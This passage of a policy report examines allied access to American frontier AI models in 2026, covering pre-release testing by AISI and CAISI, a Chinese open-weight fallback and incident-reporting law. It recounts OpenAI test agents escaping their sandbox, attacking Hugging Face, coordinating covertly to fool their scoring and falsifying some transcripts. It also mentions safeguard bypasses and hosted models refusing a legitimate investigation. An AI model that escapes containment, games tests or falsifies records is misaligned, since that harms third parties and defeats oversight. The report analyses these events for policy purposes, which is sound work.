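Opinions differ on how far Beijing will go in restricting foreign access to Chinese models. In July, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech the same month, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the speech also called for security and control, and concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing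 its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the October draft as a sign that Beijing can stop open-weight releases but isn't doing so now. Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights in November supports that reading.

Washington could also make this fallback harder to use. In July it was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others responded with a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. If the United States imposed such limits and pressed allies to follow, American policy could govern both an ally's main supplier and its backup.

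Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a state should keep its own copies of the weights and enough computers to run them. Providing the computers is harder. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A ministry or large bank could manage that, but a town council would need someone to host the model for it, which is a good reason for governments to build shared domestic hosting.

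### Allies that moved closer to Washington

Some of the strongest evidence against allies turning away is that the EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain effort, in late June, while the restrictions on Fable were in force. According to Reiners, France had objected but relented after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. A government that had concluded that Washington was too unreliable to work with would hardly have agreed to this at that time.

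The EU also wanted more American AI. When Roberto Viola, its most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign the declaration, he mainly asked for a guarantee of future access to advanced chips and models, but he did not get one, even informally. The G7 had discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to the leading models. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes European allies in early July as demanding access to models like Mythos while building their own AI for defence.

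Reiners says that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 talks. The formal controls on Fable and Mythos ended two weeks after those talks, so this is true only of the informal influence the White House has gained over new releases. For an ally that wants a model on the day of its release, that influence may matter as much as formal controls.

A state can seek access to American models while building alternatives, and the theory of hedging predicts that many states will do both. The EU opened bidding for its gigafactories about a month after it joined Pax Silica. Its behaviour is evidence against a complete break with American suppliers, but it doesn't show that the cut-off had no effect. An ally that wanted to stop relying on those suppliers in ten years would still want the best American models until then.

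Allies may also have joined Pax Silica for reasons that have little to do with AI models. It covers minerals and chipmaking as well, and European governments have become more worried about China, so even a government angry about the June order might have wanted to join.

### Mutual dependence and guarantees of access

One argument for staying with American models is that the United States needs its allies too. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so repeated cut-offs would be expensive for them. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines used to produce the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. On this view, allies would do better to strengthen what the United States needs from them than to spend heavily on second-rate copies of American models.

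France's objections to Pax Silica show that such leverage can work, since the EU kept the freedom to decide on ASML's exports. But only a few allies have comparable leverage, and using it would be risky. If the Netherlands withheld chipmaking machines, fewer chips would reach Europe's own gigafactories. Commercial dependence offers even less protection, because the June order showed that the American government can override its companies' interests within a day.

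Reiners thinks European fears of a "kill switch" are exaggerated. He considers the June order a hasty response to one security flaw, using the only tool available, and argues that a White House that wanted to coerce allies could do so with less damage to its own most profitable companies. But he thinks the fear is still driving European policy and undermining the American effort to get allies to build on American technology. He proposes that Washington guarantee access. He notes that the administration has already accepted similar reasoning about China, where it relaxed limits on Nvidia's chips in 2025 because it expected the limits to drive customers to Huawei.

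Reiners's reassurance about coercion fits the first two weeks of the cut-off better than the last few days, when approved American institutions had regained access to Mythos and foreign ones had not. A future order that exempted approved American institutions but not foreign ones would do much less damage at home, so it would be a more practical means of pressure than he allows.

Washington could revoke a guarantee too. Woodward and Rogoyski say that assurances about satellite navigation were never fully credible, even between close allies, and expect the problem to be worse for AI because the models belong to private companies with duties to shareholders and creditors. A president might also disregard a predecessor's guarantee. The letter that ended the June controls reserved the right to bring them back, so it fell far short of the credible promise that Clayton and colleagues' model requires.

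A revocable guarantee could still be useful if it changed how access is cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy if access ends. Anthropic's customers had no warning in June. With 90 days' notice, a hospital or power company could test its fallback and switch to it, avoiding most of the damage even if the US government ignored every objection. The guarantee would most help allies that had already paid for a fallback, since notice is of little use without one.

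## What happened to shared model evaluations in 2026

An institute that loses access to an American model it is supposed to test can't use another in its place, as a hospital could. Britain's AISI tested Anthropic's most capable models in April 2026 and again before the June release, but not before the next release, in September. That month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test first, and in October Britain announced that its early access would continue. The dates are mostly clear, but much of what is known about the reasons comes from anonymous officials.

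### What early access adds

Early access mainly gives a government time. On 30 March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company network, at about £65 an attempt, but none could finish it, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. In April AISI reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the public could not use, was the first to complete the institute's own 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web. An institute that tested only public models would still have thought that no model could complete such an attack.

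The government used the warning on 15 April, when two ministers told British companies in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that new models were becoming able to find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them. Anthropic had announced Mythos the week before.

AISI got a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. It completed the same network in six of ten attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six could be due to chance. If both versions had a success rate of about 45 per cent, ten attempts each would still produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress. More attempts would settle such questions,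 but testers who get a model a few days before launch have little time to run them.

For some models, early access is the only access an institute can count on. Anthropic sells Fable to the public but limits Mythos to users it has vetted, so an institute that misses the pre-release tests can't simply sign up for Mythos at launch and test it then. It could test Fable, but a poor score might reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic also used Mythos 5.1's abilities in a security product for all its enterprise customers, so British companies may have benefited indirectly from a model their own government had not tested.

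Finally, testers can report weak safeguards while the developer can still strengthen them. AISI did this for Fable 5. In a debate on 16 June, a member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos, some of which could yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The member also said that Anthropic had released the model regardless. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a record of the debate, shows that the minister confirmed the tests but did not address the claim. Anthropic may have fixed those flaws before launch, but AISI had no power to delay the release if it had not.

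### What developers have agreed to do

The British arrangement is voluntary, so a developer does not have to submit a model, wait for the results or act on them. The government has declined several times to change this. In October 2025, a minister who was asked whether AISI would get binding powers answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The minister in the June debate gave much the same answer.

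American testing is also formally voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024 and have since updated them, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In an executive order of 2 June, Trump promised a voluntary process for sharing models with the government 30 days before a broader release. Later that month, OpenAI's executives said no such process existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. In early August, officials met company leaders to finalise a review that would cover only closed models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether or when the White House would publish the details.

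The *AI Next Steps Letter* (14 May 2026) asked what the United States could do if a company stopped sharing its models with the government. The June order provided one answer. A developer now has to consider what happened to Fable before refusing CAISI access, whereas refusing AISI risks some bad publicity.

### Access granted, delayed and refused

| Date (2026) | Model and tester | Access | Basis |
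|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, AISI | Granted | AISI's published results |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview, AISI | Granted | AISI's published results |
| Before 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, AISI | Granted before release | A minister in Parliament; Anthropic |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, AISI | Reportedly lost | A report that names no source |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1, AISI | Withheld before release | Unnamed sources; later acknowledged by AISI's director |
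| Early September | GPT-6 Astra, AISI | Granted before release | Cabinet Office statement |
| About 10 September | Mythos 5, ENISA | Granted three months after release | Press reports |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, AISI | Reportedly withheld | Unnamed sources |
| 24 September | New OpenAI and Anthropic models, AISI | Request that American agencies test first | Unnamed American and British officials |
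| 11–12 October | New models, AISI | Early access to continue | Newspaper report, then a British minister |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2, AISI | Unclear | None found |

The June entry has the weakest evidence of those that report a loss. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* says only that the order "reportedly" affected AISI. That is plausible, since the order covered every foreign person and Anthropic had switched off both models. But testers may use a separate copy, so the public shutdown doesn't prove that AISI lost access. In the Lords, the minister stressed that AISI had tested both models before launch but did not say whether it still had access to them.

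On 8 July the chair of a House of Commons committee said that the United States had delayed British access to certain advanced models "in recent weeks". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, did not dispute this in his answer, which was about giving Britain more bargaining power (Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026)). The chair was talking about the country as a whole, so the exchange is poor evidence about AISI's access. The institute later described unsanctioned behaviour by agents running on Mythos 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It evidently used the model at some point, but perhaps before 12 June.

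The September refusal is much better documented. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 before releasing it, although comparable American organisations had received it. The same report cited people familiar with the matter who said the decision had caused concern within the British government and at AISI (as cited in Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that the institute lacked access.

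Anthropic has not explained the decision. In its launch announcement, the company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to widen access at home and abroad. The government therefore likely had some say in the decision.

Recent testing incidents are another possible explanation. AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests in August after agents in one of them acted against real people, and Anthropic was reviewing four incidents in which its own models had reached the open internet from supposedly closed tests. Either could have made another outside cyber test unattractive. However, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, so it could still evaluate a new frontier model.

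ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, about three months after the model's release. Anthropic had launched its successor, Mythos 5.1, nine days earlier, but ENISA did not have access to it. ENISA could still learn what Mythos 5 might do to European networks, but its findings came too late to influence Mythos 5's release.

### The White House request and its reversal

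The request became public on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Each company declined to comment to at least one of the two outlets. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to three models released on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company confirmed that AISI had gone without access to them.

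Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the US government made the request because it wanted time to secure US systems before developers shared the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

That last claim seems to conflict with the British record, because AISI tested Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release. Both could be true if the policy concerned only the order of testing, since American agencies could have gone first each time and still left AISI a few days. OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 before the June cut-off, according to a source who spoke to Axios, which suggests such a practice. Checking the official's claim would require knowing when the American agencies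 finished testing each model.

The security argument has some force. A tester who finds a serious weakness has information that attackers would want, and every extra institution that holds a powerful model is another place it could leak from. AISI also advises British companies, so without an agreed order of disclosure, British defenders might hear of a danger before American ones. But delay leaves British systems exposed for the same reasons. It could also make American systems less secure, because it keeps out a second team that might find something the Americans missed.

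British officials told the Financial Times that their fears extended beyond one model to a wider protectionist shift among American developers. In public, the Cabinet Office, which had good reason to keep Anthropic's goodwill, avoided criticising the company and emphasised that AI risks "do not stop at national borders".

Nothing in these reports suggests that Washington wanted a concession from Britain. The American lawyer Preston Byrne wrote that Britain might get earlier access if it did not lead the world in censorship, but he was giving his own opinion. The request was an instruction about who gets access first, not a sanction in the ordinary sense. American officials still learned from it that they could remove an ally's access without a law, a letter or a public announcement, and they could attach a demand next time.

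On 11 October, less than three weeks after the hold became public, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped it. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), so the account of the American decision rests on a newspaper report. On the British side, Narayan said on the record on 12 October that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access and that he was "very confident" it would be able to test the latest models.

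The Telegraph credited the arrangement to Narayan's lobbying, while he gave some of the credit to a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles. He was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country that depends on foreign technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, was an early chance to see whether the reversal had taken effect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two recently expanded verification programmes through which organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for access. These terms seem more open than those for Mythos 5.1. Some outside evaluation also continued, since the contents list of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) includes a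 report on the model's capabilities by METR, an independent American evaluator. It is unclear whether AISI tested the model before release. Narayan's assurance is therefore good evidence of a new policy but weaker evidence that it has been put into practice.

### Joint testing of a Chinese model

AISI and CAISI kept working together through the summer. On 23 July, about six weeks after the June order and a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, they published their joint assessment of the model.

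They used two tests. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets in turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then.

The other test was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview had completed in April. The attack takes place on a simulated network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The evaluators gave each model initial access to the network and limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Kimi K3 trailed the American models by a wide margin, but on average it got six steps further than GLM-5.2.

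Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, so CAISI concludes that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The test was easier than most real attacks in some respects, because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards also never stopped it from attempting this work, which matters to a government as much as the scores do.

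The assessment is solid evidence that the two institutes could still produce a joint result quickly, but weaker evidence about allies' access to models, because both governments wanted to know what a Chinese model could do and neither had to give anything up. Cooperation is harder when the model is American and the US government wants to see it first.

The Kimi K3 evaluation is also an imperfect example of testing without permission, because the institutes ran their tests before Moonshot had published the weights. According to TechInformed, Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence, so others could run the model on their own computers. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are clearer examples, because AISI tested both as open-weight models for its July comparison. Once a developer has published the weights, neither it nor its government can refuse an evaluator, limit the number of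 attempts or disconnect the model halfway through a test.

AISI can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but it gets them on the same day as everyone else, including attackers, so any flaw it finds is already in circulation. Testing closed models early partly makes up for this. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by some months on cyber tasks, so an institute that sees a dangerous ability in an unreleased American model has about that long to prepare before anyone can download a model with a similar one. If AISI lost its early access to American models, it would also lose some of its warning about Chinese ones.

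### The network of institutes

The international network of AI institutes has also continued, and its members met in Seoul in July to work on evaluation practice. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of who gets which model. Institutes can agree on how many attempts to run or how to score a partial success without any of them having the newest American system, so the network could keep meeting for years even if its members had fewer and fewer models to test.

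What an institute without early access can learn about a model depends on what other institutes share. A Japanese or Canadian institute that never receives an unreleased model could still learn from AISI's results if AISI were free to pass them on. Developers may object, because detailed results can reveal how to misuse a model. Shared methods make it easier for other institutes to rely on a summary instead, because they know how the tester produced it.

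### Whether voluntary access is enough

Commentators gave three quite different explanations for the September refusal, all in short social media posts. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the refusal "just the start of what is to come". He thinks Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He considers any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years "unserious".

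Events partly support his view. The White House request followed within weeks and showed that one office could interrupt AISI's work by asking. But the October reversal counts against the idea of a steady decline. It fits better with an undecided American government, since one determined to keep its models to itself would have had no reason to give way. Still, Narayan concedes much of McBride's point by being cautious about permanence, and an institute that has to regain access every few months is fragile even if it always succeeds.

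This is not a reason for Britain to give up on AISI, since most of the alternatives are worse. Narayan told the Commons committee that Britain was not trying to spend large sums of public money on its own frontier language model. Without one, skilled testers are among the more useful things Britain can offer Washington. If AISI lost its access permanently, its staff could still evaluate open-weight models, improve testing methods and advise British companies.

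Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called the refusal a "worrying precedent" for a different reason. He argued that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, so excluding it reduces the world's ability to find dangerous flaws. Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, which supports his claim about capacity, at least in terms of funding.

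How much the world loses by excluding one of the two institutes depends on how much their findings overlap. Suppose each would find 60 per cent of a model's serious flaws. If their findings are independent, together they find 84 per cent, and excluding one leaves another 24 per cent of the flaws undetected. If they run the same tests and find the same flaws, excluding one loses only a check on the other's work. The real loss is presumably between the two. Agencies that want a second institute to be useful should therefore let it try different methods, while still agreeing on common reporting standards.

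Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, blamed the voluntary system. He wrote that an institute that depends on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Such a law would help most in a situation like September's, where the White House only asks a company to hold back a model, because the company could reply that British law requires it to hand the model over. Without that law, the company has to choose between refusing a powerful government's request and disappointing a weaker government.

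A legal duty to allow testing would help much less against a binding American order, because the company would have to break one country's law or the other's. It might not have covered Mythos 5.1 either, because Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but Anthropic was offering this one only to American organisations. Some developers might also launch later in Britain, or not at all, to avoid the delay. The EU has a larger market and already has legal powers to evaluate models, so it is better placed than Britain to find out whether compulsory testing works.

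Newton-Rex's proposal and the present system could coexist. A law could require developers to allow tests of any model they offer in Britain, while AISI continued to rely on their goodwill for any other access. The government probably worries that compulsion would damage the relationships that now give AISI more access than any law would be likely to require, including to versions of a model with its filters turned off.

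### What an exemption for evaluators would have to specify

The United States could also protect safety testing by exempting foreign evaluators from its restrictions, as the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian payments from asset freezes. The list of approved organisations in Commerce's letter of 26 June was close to a model for this, and adding AISI to it would have been simple. Defining evaluators by institution would avoid problems with staff and contractors who may come from several countries.

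An exemption for evaluators should explicitly cover unreleased models, versions that do not refuse requests, and enough attempts to produce a reliable result. If it covered only the use of a model, a developer could comply by giving AISI the public version, with its filters and request limits in place.

Timing would be harder to agree on. Suppose a developer hands over a model 30 days before release and each institute needs 20 days to test it. If they start together, the developer has ten days to fix what they find. If AISI must wait until the Americans have finished, it has only half the time it needs, and the developer has no time to act on the results. A rule that American agencies go first could still work if it gave them a short, fixed head start. With a five-day head start, for example, AISI would finish on day 25. If the head start were open-ended, the American agencies could prevent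 AISI from finishing its tests before release.

American officials would reasonably want conditions in return. They might ask AISI to tell CAISI about any serious flaw on the same day, and to agree a date before warning British companies. These conditions would address the concern about American systems without denying AISI access to the model. After the summer's incidents, American officials could also require a secure testing environment and independent checks on it.

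Permission alone might change little, because a cautious developer could still turn evaluators away, just as banks refuse lawful aid payments. The White House made its September request without imposing a licence requirement, so an exemption from licensing would have made no difference. To be useful, the exemption would have to bind officials who make informal requests as well as those who write export rules. It could require any request to delay an evaluator to be in writing, give a reason and expire after a set number of days unless a senior official renews it. If Washington ended an institute's access, the institute should at least be allowed to finish the tests it had begun and tell the developer what it found.

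Governments would also have to decide which institutes qualify. The October reversal concerned Britain, and ENISA had taken months to get a model that was no longer the newest. A short list is easier to defend on security grounds, but it leaves most allies dependent on what the listed institutes tell them. An exemption for only one or two institutes would need a clause letting them share a summary of their findings with other allies, preferably before the model's release.

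## Evidence on incident reporting and common safety rules

Testers who find a danger and developers whose models misbehave can warn other countries only if they are free to share what they know. Several laws now require developers to report serious incidents, but only to the authorities of one state or region, and no treaty provides for sharing those reports more widely. The June cut-off may also have given developers a reason to report less, though the evidence is thin and some of it suggests the opposite.

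### Who must report, to whom and how fast

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

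California's SB 53, which requires AI developers to report safety incidents, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline but does not apply until 1 January 2027. Britain places no such duty on AI developers. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services, data centres and IT providers report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The developer of an AI model used in an attack would not have to report it.

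| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code | Act in force, code voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
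| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | New York State | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres and IT providers | British authorities | 24 hours | Not yet law |

SB 53 covers few incidents. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if someone is killed or injured. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

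Reports can cross borders only in limited ways. Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement. California law allows the state to pass incident reports to the federal government, the governor, the legislature and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. California could therefore send the federal government a report about a model that millions of Europeans use, but would need another legal basis to send it to the EU. China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities forbid sharing information about undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. It is unclear whether a way to bypass a model's safeguards counts as such a flaw.

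Companies that sell worldwide can get around much of this by reporting the same incident to each authority. That works less well if the market divides, because a developer with customers in only one country has only one authority to tell. Governments would then have to share the reports with one another. Five governments would need ten two-way confidentiality agreements, and ten governments would need 45, so a single shared agreement would be much simpler.

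Existing international schemes are voluntary. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks AI incidents through news reports and has proposed a common format for describing them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large American developers, got its members to agree in 2025 to tell one another about threats and vulnerabilities. Neither scheme confidentially warns governments of incidents abroad.

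### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the most serious known incident of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their closed environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference.

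| Date | Who learned what | How |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July | OpenAI found that agents had broken into a server it uses to distribute software packages | The server failed under the load |
| About 13 July | Hugging Face found an intruder it could not identify | Its own monitoring |
| 16 July | The public learned of the break-in | Hugging Face's blog |
| 19 July | OpenAI found that agents had broken into more of its own systems | Internal investigation |
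| 20 July | OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face | A private request to cancel stolen credentials |
| 21 July | The public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI's blog |
| 5 August | Security specialists heard a detailed timeline | Conference talk |
| 26 August | The public received an outside account of the agents' behaviour | METR's report |

OpenAI had a warning a week before the attack. After the failure on 4 July, it deleted the messages agents had been leaving for one another, fixed the flaw they had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Four days later, the agents found another way to communicate. None of the laws above clearly requires a developer to report a near miss like the one on 4 July. Yet a warning that day could have been more useful to outsiders than any later report, because they would still have had time to prepare.

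Hugging Face disclosed the attack quickly, without knowing who had attacked it, and said that it had also told the police (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. An organisation cut off from American models would face the same problem in an emergency and need the same kind of fallback.

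Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Reuters' sources said the company did not know what had happened until the attack was over. The two versions are largely compatible under Willison's timeline, in which OpenAI did find the break-in to its own systems, but only three days after Hugging Face's post. It made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

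Shorter legal deadlines would not have helped much. If the rules had covered the incident and the reporting period had started on 20 July, New York would have required a report by 23 July, the EU's code by 25 July and California by 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before all three dates. The longer delay came before a deadline that starts on discovery would apply, in the nine days between the start of the attack on 11 July and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. Better monitoring would have shortened that delay.

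California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and state senator Scott Wiener called the omission a mistake. No one was hurt, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

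OpenAI's statement of 21 July and its updates mention contact with Hugging Face, the software's maker, outside advisers and the owners of other affected accounts, but no report to any government. OpenAI may have made one in confidence, but an allied government that relied on the public record would have learned of the attack from a blog.

### What outside investigators added

OpenAI invited the evaluator METR to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another American organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

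OpenAI said in July that its models broke in to obtain the test's solutions, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they looked for a way to fool the scoring system. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found one another on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A developer that accepted the July explanation might only guard its solutions better, but METR's account suggests that it should also remove impossible tasks and stop agents from communicating.

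METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. This matters for incident reporting because a developer's report cannot be more accurate than the records it relies on. The falsification might also have brought the incident under SB 53's rule on deception, although OpenAI could reply that such small changes did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

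OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which left out most of the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

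OpenAI deserves credit for giving outside investigators more access as the work went on. It had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out. According to The Decoder, METR now wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. A foreign institute could get that much access only if the developer agreed and the American government did not object.

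Incident reports are particularly important for models that developers do not release. One of the models in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so pre-release testing would normally have missed it. If developers use more such models internally, allied governments will depend more on incident reports to learn when something goes wrong.

### Whether cut-offs discourage disclosure

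Because the June order followed a report about Fable's safeguards, a developer that finds a similar flaw might now fix it without disclosing it, and an outside tester might fear losing its own access to the model.

For a developer that cares only about money, this fear should matter when the expected cost of reporting a flaw exceeds the expected fine for staying silent. Suppose a model earns $10 million a day, so an 18-day shutdown costs $180 million. If reporting a flaw has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a shutdown, the expected cost of reporting is $1.8 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the developer would stay silent even if it were sure to be caught. The EU can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even a one-in-five chance of a €15 million fine, an expected cost of €3 million, would outweigh the cost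 of reporting.

But someone else may report the flaw first, as Amazon did in June. Suppose the chance of this is 30 per cent, and a developer that seems to have hidden a flaw then faces a 10 per cent chance of a shutdown. The expected cost of silence is $5.4 million, three times the cost of reporting. The June order may therefore have encouraged developers to report flaws that others could easily find, but discouraged them from reporting flaws only they know about. Governments have the most to gain from reports of the second kind, because they are unlikely to learn of those flaws any other way.

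Anthropic's statement in June, on the day of the order, supports the idea that developers saw a threat. The company argued that if recalling models over narrow flaws became the general standard, it would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but other developers could draw the same conclusion, because all known safeguards have some weaknesses.

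There is little sign so far that companies have stopped disclosing incidents. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI both disclosed an attack on Hugging Face, and in August AISI published an account of its own testing incident. These cases are weak evidence about whether companies are hiding incidents, because Hugging Face was the victim and OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent after Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police. Outsiders also cannot count the flaws that developers decided not to report.

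Some disclosures were also slow or incomplete. Fortune (2026) reports that in July AI executives called on OpenAI to explain more about the attack, and that OpenAI's president avoided journalists' questions while the company investigated. Forlini notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that some matters remained undisclosed even after the August reports. In November the British MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). None of these sources links the gaps to the June order, and companies also withhold information to protect trade secrets, avoid helping attackers or prepare for lawsuits.

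METR provides the most direct evidence that investigators worry about discouraging disclosure. In a footnote, it acknowledged that a critical report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders after future incidents. It said this concern had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. METR was writing about developers' willingness to cooperate in general and did not mention the cut-off.

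Lawsuits may be a stronger deterrent than cut-offs. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). On 16 November he sued the company, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Washington is not known to have ordered a cut-off of OpenAI's models after the attack, perhaps partly because an order against foreign users would not have addressed a danger inside OpenAI's own test environment. Still, developers saw a disputed finding about Fable lead to a shutdown and a real attack lead to none, so they will find it hard to predict the consequences of reporting an incident.

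### Reporting terms after the cut-off

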